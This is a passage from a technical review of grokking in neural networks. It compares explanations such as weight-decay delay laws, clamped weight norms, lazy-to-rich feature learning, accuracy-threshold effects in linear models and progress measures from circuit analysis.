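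The law is less accurate when the learning rate changes. It predicts a delay proportional to $1/\eta$, but when Truong and colleagues lowered the learning rate 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average time to generalize rose about 120-fold, from 840 to 100,350 steps. They treat a straight-line fit with an $R^2$ of 0.92 as confirmation, although the line gives negative times at the two highest learning rates.

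They also varied the modulus. As it rose from 53 to 127, the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585 steps, while the predicted delay fell only from 1,679 to 1,004. The printed predictions match the formula with the factor 2. The formula also fits multiplication modulo 97 poorly. The delay there was 3,320 steps, compared with 950 for addition. They attribute the difference to the larger norm of the memorizing solution, but this makes the logarithm only about 20% larger, which raises the prediction from 1,300 to 1,600 steps. The task can't explain much of the difference either, since the multiplication table without zero is an addition table with different labels. Some other detail of the two experiments may have differed.

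Even a perfect match would show only that weight decay determines how quickly the norm falls from one measured value to another. An experimenter has to change the norm directly to show that it causes the delay.

### The part of the weights that matters

Most of the weight norm could be irrelevant to generalization. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, makes this precise for models whose output is a linear function of the weights. A change to the weights can alter predictions on the training examples, only predictions on unseen inputs, or no predictions at all. Minimizing the training loss quickly determines the parts of the weights that affect the training examples. Only weight decay acts on the rest, so any remaining error on unseen inputs disappears slowly.

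Kim includes momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one. If $g$ is the size of the part of the weights that affects only unseen inputs, the time it takes to shrink to a small value $\varepsilon$ is approximately

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{g}{\varepsilon}.$$

Without momentum, this has the same form as the delay law, because the logarithm of a norm is half the logarithm of its square. The factor $1-\beta$ appears when weight decay is part of the loss, because momentum then accumulates the effect of the decay. If the optimizer applies weight decay directly to the weights, the factor disappears and the delay is longer.

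Kim checked these results in a model with 60 weights and 8 training examples, where 12 independent directions in weight space affected only unseen inputs and 40 affected nothing. Enlarging the weights' component along those 12 directions left the training predictions unchanged and delayed generalization by exactly the predicted time. This intervention is a better test of cause than a correlation with the total norm, though in a model this simple the outcome follows from the mathematics.

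The test loss in this linear model has no plateau, but accuracy can still jump. In the simplest case, the loss's excess over its final value falls as $e^{-2rt}$ from the moment the network has fitted its examples, where $r = \eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$. Suppose an unseen answer becomes correct once the excess has fallen to about a ten-thousandth of its starting value, which takes $4.6/r$. If the required value differs by at most a factor of two between answers, they all become correct within $0.35/r$ of one another. Kim does not settle how accuracy depends on loss. This explanation also can't account for curves in which the test loss rises or stays flat for a long time, as in the experiments of Power and colleagues.

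Kim also trained a two-layer network with squaring neurons on 158 of the 289 cells of the addition table modulo 17. The network fitted its examples after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. In a sweep over 27 combinations of learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and momentum $\beta$, the number of steps to generalize was almost exactly proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$ among the runs that generalized within the time allowed. In the run that took 10,500 steps, the test loss approached its final value at a rate of 0.00045 per step, compared with a predicted 0.00060.

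All these runs used the same starting point and training set. Kim also tracked the part of the weights that, at step 2,000, affected only unseen inputs. This part shrank several times more slowly than the test loss fell, so the network was changing its internal features, which the linear theory treats as fixed. Weight decay may set the pace of this process, but the shrinking of a fixed part of the weights doesn't fully explain it.

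### Networks with a fixed norm

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of the norm more directly by holding it fixed in a two-layer network trained with full-batch AdamW. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the paper on the delay law, so the result needs replication by an independent group.

In the first experiments, networks trained freely on addition modulo 59. They generalized when their weight norm (not squared) had fallen to about 55, and this value varied by only 1 to 2% as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. This consistency suggests a critical norm below which generalization becomes possible, though the value depended on weight decay, rising from 49 at a weight decay of 3 to 63 at 0.3.

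Then they clamped the norm. Starting after a network had fitted its examples, they rescaled all its weight matrices by a common factor after every step, so that the norm stayed at a chosen value. The table gives the median number of steps to generalize for 16 networks at each setting:

| Held norm | Relative to free training | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
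| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every one of these norms, so none of them is a threshold. A larger norm only makes generalization slower. With $\rho$ for the held norm relative to its value at generalization in free training, Truong and colleagues fit the time to generalize by

$$T \propto e^{7.5\rho},$$

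so a norm that is 10% higher roughly doubles the wait. With a limit of 20,000 steps, the highest norm would have seemed to prevent generalization, which is how the group itself had interpreted an earlier experiment.

The exponential form is less certain than the steep increase. At the highest norm, networks generalized sooner than the formula predicts. A power law in which the wait grows as about the seventh power of the norm fits the four medians at a learning rate of 0.001 slightly better than the exponential does.

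The results also don't look like a phase transition with the norm as control parameter. Such a transition should become sharper in larger systems, but the exponents fitted separately for moduli of 41, 53, 59 and 71 were 7.9, 7.6, 7.4 and 7.1, a small decline that is within the measurement error. For the smallest modulus, 31, the norm had a lower limit. Networks with the norm clamped at 0.85 times its free value fitted their training examples but didn't generalize before training stopped.

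The clamp almost completely cancels weight decay, since weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor and the clamp scales them back up. The clamped networks generalized late with a constant norm and almost no effective weight decay, which contradicts a simple version of the account in which generalization waits for the norm to fall. Networks held at the norm where free networks generalize also took about as long to generalize as the free ones. They still had to change the direction of their weights, and the norm affected how quickly they did so.

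The slowing is likely due to larger weights producing larger outputs, an explanation that doesn't require a barrier. When a network already answers every training example with great confidence, the loss has little room to fall, so it provides only a weak push toward a better solution.

When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the norm returned to its usual course and the time to generalize changed by only about 15%. They also argue that the long delays at large norms can't come from weak regularization, because networks don't reach those norms at any weight decay. But they tested this only at weight decays of 1 or more, and their own freely trained networks generalized at a norm of about 63 with a weight decay of 0.3. Weak weight decay may therefore delay generalization partly by keeping the network at a large norm for longer.

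### Growing norms and other regularizers

Truong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Golechha that found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was increasing. This suggests that falling norms aren't the general cause of grokking. They also cite work by Minegishi and colleagues, in which a sparse part of a network generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm. Gromov's network grokked modular addition without weight decay too, and solvable models of gradual feature learning can produce delayed generalization.

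Penalties other than weight decay can also lead to grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 with other penalties. One was the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favors weights of exactly zero. Another was the nuclear norm, which favors low-rank weight matrices. Both led to late generalization, and weaker penalties made it later. With the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary weight norm grew while the network generalized.

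For an absolute-value penalty of strength $\mu$, the derived delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\mu)$, as it is for weight decay. The penalty reduces a weight by the same amount $\eta\mu$ at every step, so a weight of size $w$ takes $w/(\eta\mu)$ steps to reach zero. The delay therefore grows linearly with the distance the weight has to move, rather than logarithmically as under weight decay.

The right penalty depends on the task. In one experiment, a linear model had to find 100 unknown numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a weak absolute-value penalty, the model first matched the measurements and found the correct numbers much later. With weight decay and large initial weights, the error on the unknown numbers also dropped abruptly, but the model settled on a wrong solution. Deeper versions of the model could find the correct numbers with no explicit penalty.

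These results count against the ordinary weight norm as a universal cause of grokking, but they support slow drift as an explanation. In each case with a penalty, the network quickly fits its training examples, and the weak penalty then slowly moves it through solutions that fit about equally well. Weight decay is a special case in which the penalty shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. The network generalizes only if the penalty moves it toward the underlying rule.

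### Learning rate and normalization layers

The norm also affects the effective learning rate, which is the size of a training step relative to the norm. Optimizers such as Adam take steps of roughly fixed size, so a step changes large weights by a smaller fraction than small ones. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue that the effective learning rate, rather than the norm itself, controls grokking.

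In one study, one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 117 generalized quickly with every random seed when their weights were repeatedly scaled back to their initial norm. Networks with a free norm needed strong weight decay to do the same. In a variant with normalization layers, the learning rate was kept too low for grokking for several hundred thousand steps and then raised. Raising it to 0.01 made the networks generalize, but raising it to 0.001 didn't. Larger updates can thus trigger late generalization without a fall in the norm.

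The clamp experiment suggests that the norm also has an effect of its own. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times the free value reduces the effective learning rate by a factor of only 1.5, but it made generalization about 19 times slower. Raising the learning rate eightfold at a fixed norm made generalization only 1.7 to 3.2 times faster. The two studies may agree more than they seem to. Networks usually increase their norm while they fit the training examples, so Lyle and colleagues also kept the norm low when they returned the weights to their initial norm.

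Normalization layers weaken this second effect. Such a layer rescales signals to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before it leaves the output unchanged. The total norm therefore no longer determines the size of the outputs, though it still affects the effective learning rate. In a one-layer transformer with normalization, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at generalization varied by 15 to 17% between training fractions. Only the norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last normalization layer, stayed nearly constant. Clamping any single group of weights above its usual norm at most doubled the time to generalize.

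The strong effect returned in a transformer without normalization layers. Its median time to generalize rose from 718 steps when the weight norm was held at 0.85 times its free value to 99,920 steps when it was held at 1.20 times. The dependence was about twice as steep as in the two-layer network, so that network's exponent of 7.5 is not a general constant.

Lyle and colleagues found that holding the weight norm constant no longer led to generalization in their transformers with normalization. The normalization layers made the inputs to attention too large, so attention concentrated on very few positions and became hard to train. Applying weight decay also to the adjustable scales inside the normalization layers restored generalization by shrinking the signals that reached attention, even though the overall weight norm stayed the same.

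## Slow feature learning in models with no jump between states

Networks can generalize late without weight decay, even while their weight norm grows, so shrinking weights can't be the only slow process behind grokking. Another group of explanations attributes the delay to slow feature learning. The network quickly fits its training examples using the features it starts with, while the features that generalize grow too slowly to affect test accuracy until much later. Several models of this process are simple enough to solve, and the delay in them doesn't come from the network being stuck in a competing minimum.

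### From lazy to rich learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to a late switch from lazy to rich learning. As long as the weights $w$ stay close to their starting values $w_0$, the network's output is nearly linear in them:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

While the model is close to its linear approximation around the initial weights $w_0$, the gradients of its output at $w_0$ act as fixed features, and training only fits a linear combination of them. This amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. The features change only when the weights have moved far enough for the approximation to fail.

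In the main example, a two-layer network learns the function $\frac{1}{2}(\beta\cdot x)^2$ of $D$ Gaussian inputs. Its output is

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h + \frac{c}{2}h^2 .$$

The factor $\alpha$ controls how lazy the network is. When $\alpha$ is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. The coefficient $c$ controls how well the starting features suit the task. The starting kernel has an eigenvalue of $1/D$ for linear functions but only $2c^2/D^2$ for nearly all quadratic ones, so early training strongly favors linear functions, even though the target has no linear part.

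Kumar and colleagues split the test loss exactly into the unwanted linear part, an error in the overall size of the quadratic part, and an error in its direction. In a run that groks, the linear part grows first, which helps fit the training examples but raises the test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons begin to align with $\beta$, the linear part shrinks, and the test loss falls. The delay is visible in the loss, so it isn't a side effect of how accuracy is defined.

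They identify three conditions for grokking. The starting features must suit the task poorly, the network must start out lazy, and the training set must be large enough for the network to generalize but not so large that the training and test losses fall together. With 50 training examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalized without delay. To vary how well the features suited the task, they also replaced the target with different eigenvectors of the starting kernel. The network learned the top eigenvector immediately, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.

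None of this required weight decay. With plain gradient descent, a network of 100 hidden neurons also grokked addition modulo 23 after training on 90% of the table. The weight norm rose in both this experiment and the polynomial one. Changing $\alpha$ alone could remove or lengthen the delay, both for handwritten digits and for the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. In the transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. This supports the suggestion that weight decay speeds up generalization by pushing the network out of the lazy regime. Boursier and colleagues note in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that the transition tends to come later and be less sharp without weight decay. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) concludes that grokking is a symptom of poor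 initialization and that smaller starting weights or larger targets can prevent it.

The transformer is also the weakest case for the theory, because it grokked even though its loss departed from that of the linear approximation early in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore consider the switch from lazy to rich learning sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary. They also don't predict how long the delay lasts.

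The experiments without weight decay limit the role of barriers, since gradient descent with small steps and no noise can't cross a barrier. Without weight decay, gradient descent also stops wherever the training loss is exactly zero. A network that generalizes late under these conditions must therefore still have some training loss during the plateau, however small, and a downhill path from there to the generalizing solution.

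### A threshold applied to a smooth curve

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found delayed accuracy in linear regression, where there are no features to learn. A teacher vector $T$ with $d$ components assigns each Gaussian input $x$ the answer $T\cdot x$, and a student vector $S$ starts at random and learns from $n$ examples. The test loss is the squared length of the error $S - T$. The training loss weights each direction of the error by $\nu$, the variance of the training inputs along it. With learning rate $\eta$, a direction's contributions after $t$ steps are proportional to

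$$e^{-4\eta\nu t} \ \text{(test loss)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nu\,e^{-4\eta\nu t} \ \text{(training loss)}.$$

The error shrinks slowly in directions where the training inputs barely vary. Error in these directions hardly affects the training loss but counts fully in the test loss. For large $d$ and $n$ with $d < n$, the smallest variance in any direction is $(1 - \sqrt{d/n})^2$. At $d/n = 0.9$ this is 0.0026, so late in training the test loss is about 380 times the training loss.

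Both losses fall smoothly. To define accuracy, Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold, for example 0.001. The accuracy at a loss of $L$ is then

$$\mathrm{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{2L}}\right).$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $d/n = 0.9$, the equations predict that training accuracy reaches 95% after about 2,400 steps. By then the test loss has fallen by 98%, from 1 to 0.022, but test accuracy is only 17%. Test accuracy reaches 50% after about 10,600 steps and 95% after about 22,900. The way the student learns doesn't change during this time, and Levi and colleagues conclude that the late rise can be "an artifact of the accuracy measure". The rise is also fairly gradual on a linear time axis.

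The delay grows without limit as $d/n$ approaches 1. For a very strict threshold, Levi and colleagues derive a delay of

$$\frac{1}{2\eta\,(1 - \sqrt{d/n})^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1 - \sqrt{d/n}} .$$

At the settings above, this gives about 56,000 steps, nearly three times the actual 20,500, because 0.001 isn't strict enough. Enlarging the student's starting weights multiplies both losses by a constant, which has the same effect as a stricter threshold. If $d$ is greater than $n$, the training inputs don't vary in some directions, and without weight decay a share $1 - n/d$ of the test loss never disappears.

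Other simple models behave similarly. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and Gaussian processes, and finds that adding irrelevant input dimensions lengthens the delay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024), a linear classifier generalizes late when its training examples are not quite linearly separable.

Like Kim's linear model, this one can't account for grokking curves in which the test loss rises before it falls.

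### A test error that reaches zero at a finite time

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, also study linear classifiers, but they describe grokking as a second-order phase transition. Their control parameter is training time, and their order parameter is the test error over infinitely many test examples.

In their simplest model, the inputs are points on a line. Positive examples lie to the right of a point $g$, with exponentially falling density, and negative examples are their mirror image to the left of $-g$. The classifier is a cut point $b$, which gradient descent moves exponentially toward the mean $\bar x$ of the training inputs. As long as $b$ is greater than $g$, the classifier gets the positive examples between $g$ and $b$ wrong, and its test error is

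$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{\,g-b}\right).$$

The error reaches zero when $b$ enters the gap between the classes. Just before then, the error is proportional to the remaining time, so the critical exponent is 1. In a second model, each class fills a ball in $D$ dimensions, and the misclassified points lie in a cap that the classifier's plane cuts off one of the balls. The volume of the cap gives an exponent of $(D+1)/2$.

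The transition is continuous in that the error falls to zero without a jump. But the singularity comes from the sharp edge of the data distribution, not from the motion of the cut point, which moves past $g$ as smoothly as past any other point. If the classes had Gaussian tails, the error would never be exactly zero and there would be no critical exponent. Training time also isn't a control parameter in the usual sense, because the experimenter doesn't let the system settle at each value.

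The models also give exact probabilities for different outcomes. The cut point ends up in the gap only if $\bar x$ lies between $-g$ and $g$. With two training examples per class and no regularization, the probability of this is $1 - (1+2g)e^{-4g}$, or 20% for $g = 0.1$ and 73% for $g = 0.5$. The delay between zero training error and zero test error is

$$\ln\frac{x_{+} - \bar x}{g - \bar x},$$

where $x_+$ is the smallest positive training example. The delay is long if the cut point's final position is barely inside the gap, because the cut point slows down as it gets there. In the ball model, the distribution of delays has two parts when there are many training examples. The weight along the line between the two classes settles quickly, and in some runs this is enough to separate them. The delay then depends on the starting weights. In the other runs, the remaining weights also have to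 shrink, which takes longer and gives nearly the same delay regardless of the start.

Typical training sets in these models, however, produce no noticeable delay. Žunkovič and Ilievski got a clear plateau only by moving the training examples away from the boundary between the classes.

They then trained a model on rule 30, a cellular automaton in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbors. With fixed, randomly chosen features, the measured exponents in three examples were 0.85, 0.75 and 0.84. With the measured dimension and density of the data, their formula gives 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. They derived the formula for data less concentrated at the edge than in these examples, so close agreement wasn't guaranteed.

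In another case, the features identified the two neighbors exactly, and the average error jumped by 1/4, which Žunkovič and Ilievski call a first-order transition. The neighbors have only four possible configurations, and the classifier gets a whole configuration right at once. The jump therefore comes from the small number of distinct inputs and doesn't require two free energies to cross.

### One useful feature among many useless ones

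In Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, a useful feature has to grow while the network already fits its training examples with useless ones. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Its core feature is $\varepsilon y$, which is weak but always right. Its $d$ nuisance features $z$ are Gaussian noise unrelated to the label. The model is

$$f(x) = u\,v\,\varepsilon y + w\cdot z = \theta y + w\cdot z, \qquad \theta = \varepsilon uv .$$

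The nuisance features carry no information about new examples, but in a limited training set they correlate with the labels by chance. On a new example the model gives the right sign if $\theta$ outweighs the noise from $w\cdot z$, which has standard deviation $|w|$. The test accuracy is therefore exactly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta}{|w|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

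Suppose there are more examples than nuisance features, $n > d$, and $u$ and $v$ start out equal. The nuisance weights are the fast part. By chance they can account for a share $d/n$ of the labels, and they settle at a size of about

$$|w| = (1-\theta)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-d}} .$$

Only the unexplained share, $\rho = 1 - d/n$, is left to drive the core weight. Without weight decay it follows the logistic equation

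$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon\rho\,\theta\,(1-\theta),$$

so its unit of time is $\ell = 1/(2\varepsilon\rho)$. Growth is slow because the signal $\varepsilon$ is weak, because little error remains, and because $u$ and $v$ multiply each other, so a small $\theta$ grows only in proportion to itself.

Take $n = 400$, $d = 360$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a starting value of $\theta = 0.1$. Then $\rho = 0.1$ and $\ell = 500$. The formulas of Gning and Dohmatob give a training accuracy of about 98% after 5 units of time and over 99.9% once the nuisance weights have settled. The slow part then proceeds as follows:

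| Time | Core weight $\theta$ | Nuisance norm | $\theta/\lvert w\rvert$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (after settling) | 0.10 | 2.70 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 500 | 0.23 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 1.65 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 1,500 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 77% |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.02 | 98% |
| 2,500 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 5.50 | 100% |

Test accuracy reaches 95% at a time of about 1,900. The ratio in the fourth column grows by a factor of $e$ every 500 units of time. Accuracy stays near 50% while this ratio is small and levels off once the ratio exceeds 2. Reducing the starting value of $\theta$ to 0.0001 would delay 95% accuracy until about 5,400, but the rise from 60% to 98% would still take about 1,000 units. Smaller starting values can therefore make the plateau arbitrarily long compared with the rise.

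Gning and Dohmatob confirmed in simulations with these values of $n$, $d$ and $\varepsilon$ that the wait grows in proportion to the logarithm of the initial $1/\theta$. The slowest nuisance weights take about 380 units of time to settle, so the separation between the fast and slow timescales is modest here and the early rows of the table are approximate.

During the plateau, the network stays near a saddle point, so the plateau isn't a metastable state. At the saddle point, the core weights $u$ and $v$ are both zero and the nuisance weights have settled. The loss slopes down from there to two equivalent generalizing minima, which differ in the signs of both $u$ and $v$.

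Weight decay lengthens the delay in this model. Because the core feature is weak, $u$ and $v$ both have to reach 10 for $\theta$ to reach 1, and the squared weight norm rises from about 27 to 200. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the time to 95% accuracy given by the formula rises from 1,900 to about 2,500 units. With weight decay above roughly 0.00017, the network never reaches 95%. In modular addition, stronger weight decay usually shortens the delay.

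As $d$ approaches $n$, the nuisance features can fit almost all the labels. This is the interpolation edge, and generalization slows down there for two reasons. Less unexplained error remains to drive the core weight, so $\ell$ grows as $1/\rho$. The nuisance weights also become larger, with a norm of about $1/\sqrt\rho$ times $1-\theta$, so a core weight of one half no longer gives good accuracy. The shortfall $1-\theta$ has to shrink to about $\sqrt\rho$. Since it shrinks as $e^{-t/\ell}$ at late times, this takes an additional time of about

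$$\frac{\ell}{2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\rho} .$$

With $d = 395$ instead of 360, $\ell$ rises from 500 to 4,000, and going from $\theta = 0.5$ to 95% test accuracy takes about 10,700 units of time instead of 800. These figures are rough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, because the derivation requires $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than $\rho^2$, which is 0.00016. At this signal strength, the slowest nuisance weights would need about 25,000 units to settle, longer than the core weight needs to grow, so the core weight would become the fast part and these nuisance weights the slow part.

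When $d$ exceeds $n$, the nuisance features can fit every label exactly. This leaves no error to train the core weight, so test accuracy stays near 50% if $\theta$ starts small. The model therefore also has a threshold in the amount of data, at $n = d$.

### Features that emerge in stages

In the two-layer network studied in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, the hidden neurons have to construct the useful feature, which was one of the inputs in the previous model. Tian divides the network's training into three stages.

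In the lazy stage, the output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random starting features. The hidden neurons learn only from the error signal that reaches them through the output layer. Once the output layer has converged, this signal points toward useful features, but its strength is proportional to the weight decay, so it is weak and the hidden layer changes slowly. In one experiment, networks with 2,048 neurons were trained on 2,016 examples of addition modulo 71. They grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it.

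Without weight decay, the hidden neurons receive a useful signal only until the output layer converges. Tian suggests that Gromov's network could still grok because its high learning rate strengthened this early signal. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which may have converged slowly enough for the features to form.

In the second stage, every neuron learns independently by climbing an energy function, half the squared correlation between its responses and the correct answers. For neurons that square their input and a complete addition table, this energy is proportional to

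$$\sum_k |w_k|^2\,|v_k|^2 ,$$

where $|w_k|$ and $|v_k|$ are the amplitudes of frequency $k$ in the neuron's weights for the first and second number. The same expression favors specialization in the modular-addition theory of Rubin and colleagues. Tian holds each neuron's total norm fixed, so the frequencies have to compete for it, and proves that all local maxima then have a single frequency. That explains the one-frequency neurons of trained networks, which the other theory leaves open.

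The expression also shows why the features appear late but form quickly. The growth rate of $|w_k|$ is proportional to $|v_k|^2$ and vice versa, so the stronger a frequency already is, the faster it grows. All neurons receive the useful signal at about the same time, so many of them probably develop a frequency during the same period.

In the third stage, the neurons interact through the remaining error. Neurons with similar responses push each other apart, and the error signal shifts to frequencies the network hasn't learned yet.

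Tian proves that, for modulus $M$, the generalizing maxima survive if the training set contains a random sample of on the order of $M\log M$ cells. The boundary measured in networks follows this scaling. Near this boundary, memorizing and generalizing maxima can coexist, so the theory includes competing states, but each neuron climbs from its random start to one maximum. The delay comes from the weak error signal during the lazy stage, not from neurons settling in a memorizing maximum and later escaping.

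### When small overlaps shrink again

The linear models leave out the process that the first-order theory describes, in which many neurons learn new nonlinear features. The features are fixed in the regression and perceptron models. Gning and Dohmatob provide the useful feature as a separate input, and say the next step is to study networks that have to discover it. None of these models can therefore have a mixed phase.

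Kumar and colleagues and Tian do include many neurons that learn nonlinear features, but they follow training without added noise. Rubin and colleagues instead study the long-run distribution, in which the prior makes weights near zero more probable. Suppose that a neuron with a fixed output weight has a small overlap $q$ with a cubic feature. Its correlation with the feature is proportional to $q^3$, so the slope that pulls it toward the feature is proportional to $q^2$. With suitable units and a weight decay of strength $\kappa$, the overlap changes as

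$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q^2 - \kappa q .$$

Without weight decay, an overlap of 0.01 takes 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 9 more to reach 1. The overlap plateaus and then rises suddenly, even though there is no barrier. With weight decay of $\kappa = 0.02$, the same initial overlap shrinks to zero because it must start above 0.02 to grow. Weight decay has created a barrier, and only noise or the influence of other neurons could carry the neuron over it.

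A quadratic feature, by contrast, faces no initial barrier, as in Nguyen and Barbier's theory, because its pull on a small overlap is proportional to $q$, as is that of weight decay. The main example of Kumar and colleagues has a quadratic target, while the transition of Rubin and colleagues depends on a cubic part. However, Kumar and colleagues also observed grokking with cubic and quartic targets, again without weight decay or noise. The same kind of feature can therefore emerge by slow growth in one experiment and face a barrier in another. An experimenter could distinguish the two by giving the neurons different starting overlaps. Under slow growth, the delay would lengthen steadily as the starting overlap gets smaller, while a barrier would make neurons that start below a cutoff fall back.

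## Which internal measures jump and which change smoothly

A first-order transition needs an order parameter that jumps. A good order parameter takes clearly different values in memorizing and generalizing networks. Ideally, computing it doesn't require the test labels, so that it isn't just test accuracy in another form. Its change should also sharpen as the system grows, since a steep curve at one size could be a crossover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets similar requirements and adds that the quantity should relate to the mechanism, not only to final accuracy.

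### Why test accuracy is a poor order parameter

Test accuracy separates the two kinds of network, but measuring it requires the test answers, and it can make a gradual change look sudden. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) studied abilities that seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

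The arithmetic of GPT-3 models fits this explanation. It seemed to improve abruptly with size when Schaeffer and colleagues counted fully correct answers, and smoothly when they counted wrong tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). They also created a jump in image networks whose error fell smoothly with size, by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a threshold. They claim only that the choice of metric may explain the reported cases, and don't rule out that language models can acquire abilities abruptly.

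In modular addition the answer is a single token, so the fifth power doesn't apply. Accuracy still has a threshold, because an answer is correct only when the right output exceeds all the others. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) measured the margin, the right output minus the largest wrong one, in networks of 128 squaring neurons trained on 35% of the addition table modulo 97. Test accuracy reached 95% at about step 12,600, when the median margin was about 0.11. The margin then rose to 0.47 by step 20,000 and 0.61 by step 100,000. Most of the improvement in the outputs therefore came after accuracy had almost stopped rising.

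However, the threshold doesn't explain everything, because the test loss, which has no threshold, also drops suddenly in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

### A circuit that forms during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues looked for gradual progress behind this drop by first working out how the trained transformer adds. Its embedding turns each number $x$ into sines and cosines of $2\pi kx/113$ at five key frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. Attention and the layer of 512 neurons after it multiply these waves together and combine the products into waves in the sum, using identities such as

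$$\cos(\omega x)\cos(\omega y) - \sin(\omega x)\sin(\omega y) = \cos(\omega(x+y)).$$

The output weights then score each candidate answer $z$ with cosines of $x+y-z$, as in Gromov's construction. One frequency would not separate the candidates well. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 of the maximum score. The same wrong answer gets −0.990 at $k = 35$, so adding the two waves rules it out.

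For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in the waves of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activity. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the waves in $x+y$ in these neurons, the loss fell by 77%, so the rest of the activity was slightly harmful noise.

They used the circuit to define two progress measures, quantities that improve smoothly before a visible change in behavior. Both start from the network's outputs for all pairs of numbers, split into waves in $x$ and $y$. Restricted loss is the loss when only the constant and the waves at the key frequencies are kept. It falls when the circuit works, even if memorized answers still spoil the full output. Excluded loss is the training loss when the key frequencies are removed. Memorization is spread over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones hardly affects it, but a network that relies on the circuit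 does much worse without them.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Concentration on few frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls | nearly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises | rises slowly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | rises sharply |

The last column is the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the strengths of the frequencies in the weights are. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The circuit therefore forms while test loss is flat, and test loss drops suddenly when weight decay removes what remains of the memorizing solution. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed.

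All five runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The measures also don't predict when a network will generalize, because Nanda and colleagues calculated them using key frequencies taken from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as the usual procedure for progress measures. Another version avoids using the finished network by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value.

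An abrupt improvement can also occur without a delay. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every training step. Training and test loss fell together, in several sudden drops, as the model learned different digits. With only 700 examples, a large gap opened between training and test loss. Nanda and colleagues suggest that each part of a circuit is useful only once the others have begun to form, so the parts speed up one another's growth. This feedback would explain why the loss falls so steeply, while the delay would come from limited data.

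### How far ahead of accuracy the measures move

Mehendale and Chopra tracked the same two losses in 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. On average, restricted loss was halfway through its fall 1,966 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise 1,026 steps before. Test accuracy was already about 60% some 900 steps before it reached 95%, so restricted loss was roughly 1,000 steps ahead of the middle of the rise in accuracy, while excluded loss moved at almost the same time as accuracy. In Nanda and colleagues' run, excluded loss rose much earlier, during the plateau.

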